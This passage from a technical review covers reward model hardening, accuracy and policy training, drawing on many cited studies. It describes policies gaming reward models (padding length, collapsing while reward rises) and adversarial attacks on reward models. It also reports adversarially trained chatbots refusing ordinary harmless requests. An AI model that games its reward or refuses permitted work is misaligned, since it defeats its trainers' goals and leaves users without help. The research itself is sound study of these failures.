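The 3B model resisted the three editing attacks best, and the 8B model did about as badly as the 1B model. Inserted sentences succeeded more often as model size increased. So greater accuracy didn't reliably make the models more robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a 2025 study of text classifiers, similarly found that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

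The 3B result is still encouraging for developers who want both robustness and agreement with human preferences. This model started from the same language model as the 3B models that Tamber and colleagues trained. It withstood simple edits about as well as their combined model (57.3% against 62.7%) and was about ten points more accurate on RewardBench 2. Training on much more preference data may therefore protect against some attacks as well as adversarial training does, though the 8B model was trained on the same data and did much worse.

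Attack success only partly explains why the models differ. An attacker has to close the gap between the scores of the rejected and preferred responses, so a reward model that scores them further apart is harder to fool, even if each edit changes its scores just as much. A policy may not need to close this gap, because it gains from any increase in score.

### Gains in language classifiers, losses in chatbots

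Adversarial training improved the accuracy of language models years before anyone used it on reward models. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. During training, they shifted the numbers that represent each word, much as PGD does. The average score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. Zhu and colleagues contrast these gains with the losses of 10 points or more reported for image classifiers.

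With adversarial training, RoBERTa-large's score rose from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical with only 8,500 training examples, but by only 0.4 points on MNLI, which has 393,000. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar trend in images, where adversarial training helped most when data was scarce. This trend might also explain why hardening lowered clean loss in the reward models of Tamber and colleagues, whose preference data was tiny compared with the Skywork-Reward-V2 dataset.

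Chatbots often lose more. Developers train them adversarially so that they refuse harmful requests even when someone has disguised the request. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, did this by shifting the representations of harmful prompts. As they allowed larger shifts, the chatbot became more robust and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went down. Later experiments in *MixAT* (2025) applied the method to Llama-3-8B:

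| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversation | 73.3 | 65.7 |
| Harmless requests that the model answered | 98.0% | 48.4% |
| Harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded | 90.0% | 82.5% |

The model's knowledge score fell by less than three points, but it refused half of the harmless requests in a test designed to detect excessive refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues describe a similar failure in a chatbot that other researchers had trained on attacks made of actual text. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so it had learned to refuse blunt phrasing as well as harmful content.

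The difference comes partly from the training objectives. Xhonneux and colleagues trained their models to answer every harmful prompt with the same refusal. A model can meet that objective by refusing too often, so they added a second loss on ordinary conversations. Tamber and colleagues' penalty only requires that an altered response not outscore its original, and the ordinary preference loss continues to reward correct rankings. A reward model can still overcorrect, for example by learning to mark down anything that looks like an edit. It might then penalize a response for fulfilling a request for a poem in dialect or a list of common misspellings.

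## What reward model accuracy is worth to the trained policy

Policies trained on either the paraphrase-regularized reward model or the strongest adversarially trained one were about as good as policies trained on more accurate reward models. Other researchers have trained policies on reward models of differing accuracy and found that higher accuracy usually helps. But one more point of accuracy improves the policy only slightly, and the benefit depends on which pairs the reward model ranks correctly and how far apart it scores them.

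### The accuracy paradox

An early experiment found that the most accurate reward models did not produce the best policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024; not the group behind ODIN) trained T5 language models of three sizes, all small by current standards, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Other reward models then scored the policies' answers.

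| Quality | Training steps of the reward models | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfit, and that the moderately accurate ones gave rewards better suited to each task.

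The design can't separate the effects of accuracy and training time, because the reward models differed in both. Longer training also changes how far apart a reward model's scores are, which could affect the policy by itself. A cleaner test would hold training time and the spread of scores fixed.

Another weakness is that the judges were wrong about a quarter to a third of the time, which made them barely more accurate than the best reward models under test. Chance may also have contributed. If results vary between training runs, the best policy will probably come from one of the many moderately accurate reward models, even if accuracy helps a little.

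### Why an accurate ranking can be slow to learn from

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that small distances slow learning. Their central quantity is the reward variance, the average of

(score − average score)²

over the responses that the policy produces to a prompt. If the starting policy's reward variance is low, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

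(reward variance)^(−1/3)

When the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the gradient that updates the policy is close to zero. The proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly either, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time. Both the reward model's own score and true quality therefore improve slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

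For an example, take a policy that gives a complete, a partial and a wrong answer equally often. Their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0, so average quality is 0.5. A policy gradient update raises a response's log-probability, before normalization, by

step size × probability × (score − average score)

The table shows the average quality after one update with a step size of 3. The last column uses rescaled scores, explained below.

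| Reward model | Scores for complete, partial, wrong | Accuracy | Reward variance | Quality after one update | Quality with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, tiny gaps | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 100% | 0.00007 | 0.503 | 0.83 |
| Partial and wrong swapped | 1, 0, 0.5 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.600 | 0.76 |
| Complete and partial swapped | 0.5, 1, 0 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.560 | 0.58 |

Training with the perfect ranking takes about 30 updates to match one update with the reward model that swaps the order of partial and wrong answers. With enough updates, both produce a policy that always gives the complete answer.

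The reward model that swaps complete and partial answers also improves the policy at first, because it discourages wrong answers. But further training makes the policy give only partial answers, and its quality falls back to 0.5. So two reward models with the same accuracy and reward variance can produce very different policies.

### Testing the theorem on language models

Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. They also compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. They put all the scores on the same overall scale.

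| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models raised it more than the gold model did. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under the trained models and sometimes fell.

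After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures probably understate how useful accuracy is. The five trained models rank in the same order by reward variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so they can't show which of the two mattered. Much of the contrast comes from the artificially compressed model. The experiment confirms that extreme compression slows learning, but it is weak evidence that variance matters more than accuracy among ordinary reward models.

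### Rescaling within each group of samples

Many developers now use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example above, this makes the perfect ranking's tiny score gaps as large as those of the other two models. The perfect ranking then gives the best policy after one update, with a quality of 0.83 compared with 0.76 and 0.58 for the others. The slow learning in the example therefore comes from the scale of the scores, which GRPO normalizes.

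Multiplying all scores by one constant is a cruder correction, and it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. They suggest that the scaling amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal. They also used GRPO to compare public reward models, and again found that different policies did best with different reward models. That comparison did not include the compressed gold scores, which would have been the most direct test.

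Theoretical papers on GRPO differ on how reward variance affects learning. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size, with larger steps where scores are close together. *MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee more progress under GRPO, once some constants are rescaled. That conclusion seems premature, because dividing by the standard deviation gives nearly every group the same variance, and the rescaled constants may hide the quantity in question.

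Noise is the better reason to expect a remaining effect. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, proves that the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance, all else equal. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards therefore quadruples the minimum error.

Errors in the scores cause a similar problem. Suppose eight sampled responses all correctly name the capital of France, but their scores differ by a few hundredths because of wording. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which enlarges these differences until they influence the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would on another prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that this division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are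 noisy and tightly clustered. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, omitting the division improved the quality and diversity of the policy's responses.

So the theorem's extreme case, a perfect ranking with tiny gaps between rewards, matters little under GRPO. A real reward model whose gaps have shrunk to about the size of its errors will still train the policy poorly, but it will also misrank many of the policy's responses, so an accuracy test on those responses would reveal the problem.

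### What hardening does to the gaps

Hardening can widen or narrow the gaps between scores, and its effect on the policy depends on which part of each gap changes. For a policy that produces all its responses equally often, as in the example, the initial gain in quality is proportional to the covariance between score and true quality. Reward variance from an exploitable feature adds nothing to this gain unless the feature correlates with quality.

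Suppose a score is the sum of a quality part and a length part, which are unrelated and vary equally. The table shows how three changes would affect the initial rate of improvement.

| Change to the scores | Ordinary policy gradient | Rescaled within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the length part | no change | 41% faster |
| Halve every gap | 50% slower | no change |
| Halve only the quality part | 50% slower | 37% slower |

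Removing length from the reward halves its variance but does no harm here, and it helps under GRPO because the rescaled score then depends only on quality. Methods such as ODIN are designed to do this. Halving every reward gap matters only without rescaling, and a developer could undo it with a larger step size and a smaller KL penalty. Halving only the quality part does harm with or without rescaling. The paraphrase penalty could have this effect on qualities that paraphrases only partly preserve.

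Training on adversarial pairs like those of Adv-RM should change the score gaps less, because it mainly lowers the scores of text that the starting policy rarely writes. Developers can check this with little compute by scoring several of the starting policy's responses to each prompt, before and after hardening the reward model, and comparing the spread of scores and the accuracy.

### Errors that do little harm

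Some ranking errors barely affect the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on reward variance, shows that policy gradient training generally doesn't move a policy toward responses that score below its current average, so ranking two such responses in the wrong order usually does no harm.

A reward model's error can even help the policy if it lowers the score of a mediocre response. In one simulation, the best response had a quality of 1, a more common one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. A policy trained on the true qualities soon produced almost nothing but the 0.8 response and got stuck there. When the reward model wrongly scored that response at −1, the policy learned to produce the best one directly.

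Shang and colleagues saw something similar in a language model that had to follow two extra instructions in each response. When the model started out much better at one instruction, giving half credit for following either could lead it to learn only that one, while giving credit only for following both could lead it to learn both. The experiment used GRPO, so rescaling rewards within groups doesn't prevent the problem.

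Errors on responses that the starting policy rarely writes also do little harm at first. But the proof covers longer training only if the starting policy writes these responses exponentially less often, so it gives little reassurance about exploits that a policy discovers late in a long run.

Shang and colleagues also trained each of four language models against 13 public reward models. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that does not count errors when every worse response scores below the policy's average. The new version usually predicted the gain in gold score better, but no correlation reached 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to be about 0.55 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so these results are compatible with accuracy having no effect or a moderate one. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy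 on the prompts used to train the policies.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Two reward models with almost the same accuracy can also rely on different features. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two responses before naming the better one. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by less than a point on each of three test sets. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

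The written comparisons suggest why. On the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, 62.4% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with unsound reasons, such as praise for bullet points when the real difference was empathy, compared with 36.9% for Qwen3-14B. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them.

Across the reward models tested, policy quality correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.22 to 0.38) but strongly with the share of pairs where the model got both the choice and the reasons right (0.92 to 0.96). The contrast is probably exaggerated, because there were few reward models, their accuracy on one test set ranged only from 73% to 76%, and a single collapsed policy can strongly affect such correlations.

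Lai and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled comparison. They trained one 8-billion-parameter reward model only to choose correctly and another to choose correctly for sound reasons. The two models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each test set, but the policy trained with the first averaged 57.6 over eight benchmarks, and the policy trained with the second averaged 59.7.

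*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy, and that how easily the reward model could be exploited mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy gained reward mainly by writing longer answers, while with a 72-billion-parameter one, response lengths stayed much more stable.

### Which test pairs predict overoptimization

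Accuracy can also look unimportant because the test pairs are poorly chosen. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used 14 reward models to compare 16 ways to build a test of math solutions. They measured how much each model was overoptimized under best-of-n sampling, with n up to 1,024. They fitted the curve of Gao and colleagues to both the reward model's score and the true accuracy of the selected solutions, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true-accuracy curve. A value of zero means the curves coincide.

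The table shows how much of the variation in this measure (r²) several test designs explained, for two policies.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | What counts as right | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one by a person | one by GPT-4 before alignment | correct one scores higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| one rewritten by GPT-4o | one by GPT-4 before alignment | correct one scores higher | 0.18 | 0.12 |
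| one rewritten by GPT-4o | one from a random model | correct one scores higher | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| one rewritten by GPT-4o | one in three styles | correct one scores highest | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| one rewritten by GPT-4o | three from random models | correct one scores highest | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| three from random models | three from random models | every correct one beats every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

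RewardBench uses the design in the top row for math, and it predicted almost nothing. The human solutions average 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written ones, so a reward model can tell them apart by length without checking the math. Losing a few points on those pairs is therefore poor evidence that hardening has made a reward model less useful. The best designs used many responses, drawn from varied sources and differing in little besides correctness.

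The degree of overoptimization also explained more than 70% of the variation in the quality of policies trained with PPO. But the test that best predicted overoptimization, with an r² of almost 0.9, had an r² of 0.74 for PPO results, while another test reached 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. With only 14 reward models, the difference could also be due to chance.

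These results suggest that reward model accuracy is useful, provided it covers the right responses. In math, where the correct answer doesn't depend on preference, the reward models that ranked varied solutions well were also the ones best-of-n sampling exploited least.

### Why hardening can't replace accuracy

Low exploitability is valuable only if the reward model still distinguishes better responses from worse ones. A reward model that gives every response the same score is impossible to exploit, but a policy can't learn anything from it. A hardened reward model that ranks responses badly is worse, because it reliably moves the policy in the wrong direction.

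Of four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy on RewardBench (65.4) but the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most reward by its own scores, but not by the gold model's. In their experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold score at a lower KL divergence from their starting point.

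Best-of-n sampling keeps only the highest-scoring response, so the size of the gaps between scores does not matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Consistent with this, Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 accuracy closely tracks best-of-n results. Accuracy predicted PPO results less reliably, and policies could do much worse when their reward model came from a different model family.

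### What a point of accuracy was worth to users

Frick and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they had people judge the trained policies. They used nine reward models to label responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO, and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. The table compares the policies' Arena scores with each reward model's accuracy in predicting users' earlier votes on hard prompts.

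| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

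The untrained starting model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no visible improvement. A straight line fitted to the nine results rises by about 4 Arena points for each point of accuracy, with a standard error of about 1.6. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 4-point lead means winning about 50.6% of comparisons. This is only a correlation, since the reward models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that users gain little from one more point of accuracy and a noticeable amount from five.

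DPO probably makes accuracy look more important than it would be in reinforcement learning. The training pairs depended only on the order of the scores, so the size of the gaps between them couldn't affect the policies. The policies also learned from responses collected beforehand, so they had less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may favor different reward models.

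Accuracy on individual pairs predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of up to 0.77. How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 existing chatbots matched users' ranking barely predicted those scores. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots almost perfectly on hard prompts, but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs and produced one of the weakest policies. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

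A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the results (correlation 0.80) slightly better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any category where the reward model is weak. A loss of accuracy concentrated in one category, such as safety, may therefore do more damage than the same average loss spread evenly across categories.

One of the nine reward models, Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, was hardened by training on data designed to counter known biases. On hard prompts, it matched slightly fewer votes than always picking the longer answer would have. Yet the policy trained with it scored higher than those trained with four reward models that matched more votes. It also ranked second among the nine at picking correct answers over incorrect ones, so where it disagreed with voters, they may have been favoring something other than correctness.

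## What the cases share and where they differ

The studies used different data, starting models and test sets, so the table below can't be used to rank their methods. "Accuracy" is the change in percentage points on each study's own test. Arrows run from the ordinary reward model to the hardened one.

| Method | Hardens against | Accuracy | Exploitability | Effect on the policy | Main weakness of the design |
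|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | length | −0.9 | rank correlation with length 0.42 → 0.01 | better responses at similar length | penalty compares responses across prompts, not within pairs |
| Bias fitting | length | −0.4 and +0.9 (two models) | no direct test; selected responses 16% shorter | best-of-8 win rate 73.8% → 76.4% | can't tell padding from deserved length |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | padding | −0.8 | no direct test; padding affects scores less | best-of-64 math 62.1% → 62.8% | significance test allowed a loss of up to 5 points |
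| HARVE | three or four known flaws per model | +5.3, hard pairs only | 24 points more accurate on those flaws | not measured | test results guided the tuning |
| Paraphrase penalty | sensitivity to wording | −3.2 | altered pairs +3 to +4, but −2.2 on safety | about 53% wins at equal length | apparently one ordinary model for comparison |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | extreme scores | −0.1 (easy −6.5, hard +7.9) | gold score kept rising instead of stalling | win rate 8.4% → 9.0%, much shorter responses | 8B baseline came from another team |
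| RRM | features unrelated to the prompt | +3.5 | quality held up fairly well in Adv-RM's tests | best-of-64 win rate 40.5% → 62.8% | much of the benefit may come from length |
| Adv-RM | unusual responses that score too high | +0.7 | two to three times as many useful training steps | slightly higher peak quality | RewardBench scores decided which checkpoints to keep |
| Evolving penalties | 20 habits of one policy | +0.1 | a new policy found mostly new exploits | quality rose, then declined | a single task, counseling |
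| PET | responses that best-of-n selects | not reported | win rate without KL penalty 7.2% → 40.8% | with KL penalty 40.2% → 36.0% | a single strength |
| Combined adversarial training | edits and inserted sentences | −0.4 | simple edits succeed 93.3% → 62.7% | 46% wins, 43% losses | clean loss decided the strengths |

Most entries in the exploitability column are indirect measures, such as a correlation with length or the success rate of an attack. Researchers tested the sum-to-zero penalty, Adv-RM, the evolving penalties and PET most directly, by training a policy long enough to see whether quality would stall or fall. They reported no clear loss of average accuracy for any of the four, although PET's developers did not report accuracy at all. The paraphrase penalty had the clearest loss, but nobody optimized a policy heavily against that reward model. So no experiment in the table shows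 a reward model that clearly lost average accuracy and also resisted exploitation during long policy training.

### How large a change has to be

The standard error of a reward model's accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of n test pairs it ranks correctly. At 83% accuracy on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, the standard error is 0.7 points. If two models were tested on separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference between them would be √2 times as large, or about 1 point. Adv-RM's gain of 0.7 points would then be weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

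Because both models ranked the same pairs, we can compare them more precisely. An unusually hard pair lowers both models' accuracy, and the difference between them depends only on the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If, out of n pairs, only the ordinary model is right on b and only the hardened model is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (c − b)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. The table applies these formulas to a gain of 0.7 points.

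| Share of pairs on which the models disagree | Standard error of the difference | A 0.7-point gain, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.26 points | 2.7 |
| 5% | 0.41 points | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.58 points | 1.2 |
| 28% (unrelated errors) | 0.97 points | 0.7 |

Bukharin and colleagues give each model's accuracy but not the number of disagreements, so their 0.7 points could be fairly good evidence of an improvement or almost none. Reporting b and c would show which, and would take no extra work.

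The number of pairs matters more for a single part of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy on Safety by 5.7 points. Safety has 740 pairs, so this fall is 2.9 standard errors even without the sharper comparison. The same fall would be 2.0 standard errors on a part with 358 pairs, and about one on a part with 100. The falls on the other three parts are 1.3 to 1.5 standard errors each, but accuracy fell on all four parts, by about 97 pairs in total, or 3.4 standard errors.

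The size of a gain or loss on RewardBench depends on how the pairs are weighted. The overall score averages the four parts instead of counting every pair equally, so one Chat Hard pair moves it by 0.055 points and one Reasoning pair by about 0.017. Adv-RM got 13 more Chat Hard pairs right, which adds 0.7 points. That equals its whole improvement, because its changes on the other three parts cancel out. Chat Hard has 15% of the pairs but contributes more than 60% of the sampling variance of the average, because it is small and the models get many of its pairs wrong. RRM's gain is 3.5 points averaged over parts but 1.4 averaged over pairs, while the loss from the paraphrase penalty is 3.7 points over parts and 3.2 over pairs. Wu and colleagues average over pairs and warn that their figures aren't directly comparable with RewardBench's own.

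RM-Bench also averages over subjects, so its overall score barely reflects the changes that Hong and colleagues report within them. With the strongest sum-to-zero penalty, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 60.1% in math, rose from 69.2% to 70.0% in chat, and hardly changed in code and safety.

All these standard errors treat the two reward models as fixed. Retraining the same model with the data in a different order would change its accuracy somewhat, and the studies allow only rough estimates of how much. Wu and colleagues trained models with five strengths of the paraphrase penalty, and accuracy on the original pairs varied between 80.2% and 83.3% with no clear trend. If we treat those five results as repeated runs, their standard deviation is 1.3 points. The single ordinary model scored 85.5%, which is 3.6 points above their mean. A gap that large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of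 the time. The loss is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than 3.4 standard errors would suggest.

The same exercise supports the opposite finding in Tamber and colleagues' experiments. Their 17 hardened 3-billion-parameter models, including two trained with the combined method, averaged 65.1% on RewardBench 2, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 65.3% for the ordinary model. Any one of these models could score a point higher or lower by chance. Chance affects the average less, but it is still being compared with only one ordinary model.

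### Does the exploitable feature predict the test labels?

A reward model should lose accuracy when it stops using a feature that helps predict the labels, and the results on length and style fit this well. ODIN and bias fitting both lost accuracy where the longer response won and gained it where the shorter one won, and the sum-to-zero penalty did the same with elaborate style. In the clearest test of the opposite case, Li and colleagues planted a flattering phrase unrelated to quality, and removing its effect made their reward model more accurate.

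A feature can predict the labels and still be removed with little loss of accuracy. In ODIN's test set, the longer response won 66% of the time, yet removing length from the reward lowered accuracy by less than a point. Singhal and colleagues roughly halved their WebGPT model's correlation with length without losing any accuracy. In both cases, the ordinary models relied on length more than the labels justified. The loss should depend on how much the feature adds to what the reward model already captures about a response, which is harder to measure than a correlation.

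The paraphrase penalty doesn't fit this pattern easily, because nobody has identified a feature that would explain its losses on Safety and Chat Hard. The penalty may, however, have weakened many small clues at once.

### Do the test pairs contain it?

Accuracy can change only on pairs where the two responses differ in the exploited feature. Almost every pair differs in length, but hardly any RewardBench response is gibberish or lacks punctuation. We would therefore expect Adv-RM's accuracy to stay about the same whether or not its training also led the reward model to give low scores to good but unusual responses. The typos and stray sentences that Tamber and colleagues studied are also rare in ordinary test pairs.

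RRM supports this explanation best. Its accuracy fell by 4 points on Reasoning, nearly four standard errors. RewardBench's math pairs contain a formatting clue, the boxed answer, that RRM's training discourages the model from using. On Chat Hard, where many of the wrong responses are polished, accuracy rose by 14 points.

The paraphrase results are partial evidence against it, because the ordinary model still led by about 4 points on reworded pairs in Chat Hard.

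If a reward model is just as accurate on a test after being made harder to exploit, it may have lost nothing useful, or the test may not contain the responses on which it got worse. Finding out which is true requires testing it on new pairs of responses.

### Does stronger hardening cost more?

Stronger hardening lowers accuracy more in some experiments. As Hong and colleagues increased the sum-to-zero penalty, accuracy on easy pairs fell steadily, from 88.4% to 81.9%. Normalizing the scores, the strictest constraint they tried, lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points even on familiar data. Li and colleagues got their best RewardBench accuracy with a moderate setting, and accuracy dropped sharply with the strongest.

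Weaker constraints in the same experiment did much less harm. A hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between two scores once it reaches a fixed size, changed accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.3 points. A loss that pushed the scores further apart than usual lowered accuracy in every condition, so loosening the constraint doesn't always help.

Other results contradict a simple link between strength and cost. The paraphrase penalty cost about 3 points at its weakest setting and no more than that at a setting ten times as strong. Training against inserted sentences goes the other way:

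| Strength of training against inserted sentences | Attack success | RewardBench 2 | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33% | 65.3% | 61.3% |
| Weak | 0.35% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| Medium | 0.03% | 65.8% | 61.0% |
| Strong | 0.02% | 67.3% | 61.2% |

The gain on RewardBench 2 may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a growing loss of agreement with human preferences, at least within the range of strengths that Tamber and colleagues allowed.

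The strength of a penalty seems to matter mainly when the penalized feature helps predict human preferences. People rarely prefer an answer because it contains a random sentence from Wikipedia, so the penalty for rewarding one can be strong without losing much agreement. Length and style do help predict preferences, so each increase in the penalty on them discards more useful information.

A fixed correction can also fail to help. Zhang and colleagues tried dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length, but this did no better than leaving the scores unchanged. They also tested a zero-centering penalty, with weights up to 0.1, that squares the sum of the two scores in each pair. This prevents a high-scoring pair from offsetting a low-scoring one, which can happen with Hong and colleagues' batch penalty. Zhang and colleagues left both the length correction and the penalty out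 of their default recipe.

### Are the added examples close to ordinary responses?

Adv-RM added responses so strange that two reward models disagreed about them far more than usual, and accuracy held steady. Wu and colleagues added a close paraphrase of every training response, and accuracy fell even without the paraphrase penalty. A reward model can learn about strange text without changing how it ranks normal text, but learning about paraphrases almost certainly affects that ranking.

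These two studies also differ in the amount of added data, about 1,000 pairs in one and a paraphrase of every response in the other. Comparing models within Tamber and colleagues' study is cleaner, since the starting model and preference data stay the same. Training on paraphrases gave 64.3% to 64.6% on RewardBench 2 across three strengths, and training on inserted sentences gave 65.7% to 67.3%. The ordinary model scored 65.3%, between the two ranges. But training on typos and swapped words, which also look nothing like normal text, gave 64.3% to 65.7%, and the paraphrase models had the lowest clean loss. I would put little weight on differences this small if they didn't agree with the larger loss that Wu and colleagues found.

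Two cases suggest that nearby examples are not harmful in themselves. RRM more than tripled its training set by pairing ordinary responses with prompts they weren't written for, and its average accuracy rose. Baldo and colleagues enlarged their training set by half, adding 15,000 pairs of normal-looking counseling replies, and accuracy stayed the same.

Wrong labels in the added training pairs may be what lowers agreement with human preferences. RRM's labels are mostly reliable because they depend on which response fits the prompt. Methods that add paraphrases give each one the original's rating, even though it may be clumsier or slightly less precise. Adv-RM's labels are sometimes wrong too, but the errors hardly affect the ranking of ordinary answers unless the mislabeled response looks normal rather than being gibberish. Researchers could test this explanation by having people check the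 labels of the added pairs and retraining the reward model on only the confirmed ones.

### Limits common to the studies

Few of the groups repeated their training runs. In experiments with a gold reward model, Hong and colleagues used four random seeds and Bukharin and colleagues used three, but neither group reports repeated runs for its main test on real preference data.

The reward models are also small. Most have 8 billion parameters or fewer, PET's main experiments used 1 billion, and Tamber and colleagues did most of their comparisons at 3 billion. Hong and colleagues found that the benefit of their penalty grew with size within each model family, but only between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Whether a much larger reward model would lose more or less accuracy from hardening is an open question.

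Several of the accuracy figures are weak evidence about human preferences, because RewardBench and RM-Bench mostly test correctness. Where researchers tested on people's own choices, most changes were small, ranging from a loss of 1.7 points for REFORM on safety data to a gain of 2.6 points on Stack Exchange votes when Singhal and colleagues added random pairs. Accuracy on human labels fell by 8 to 9 points when they balanced their data by length, but balancing also removed training pairs.

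The evidence that hardening improves policies comes mostly from AI judges, which can share a reward model's biases. Bukharin and colleagues had people and language models check their attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. A language model had to give the same verdict with the two responses in either order, so some of the gap may come from inconsistency rather than shared bias. For attacks on the other two reward models, Llama 405B's confirmation rates were close to the human rates. Still, Bukharin and colleagues included both Llama 405B and the successfully attacked Nemotron reward model among the judges of the policies trained with Adv-RM.

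A shared bias could distort the results in either direction. A judge that favors long answers will underrate a policy whose reward model has stopped rewarding length, while a judge that generated the paraphrases used to train the reward model may overrate the policy. *ODIN* controls for length by training policies under many settings and plotting each one's win score against its average response length. A method counts as better only if it wins more at the same length. This works because length is easy to count. Asking people is the more reliable way to check for an overconfident tone or undeserved agreement, but few of these studies did so.
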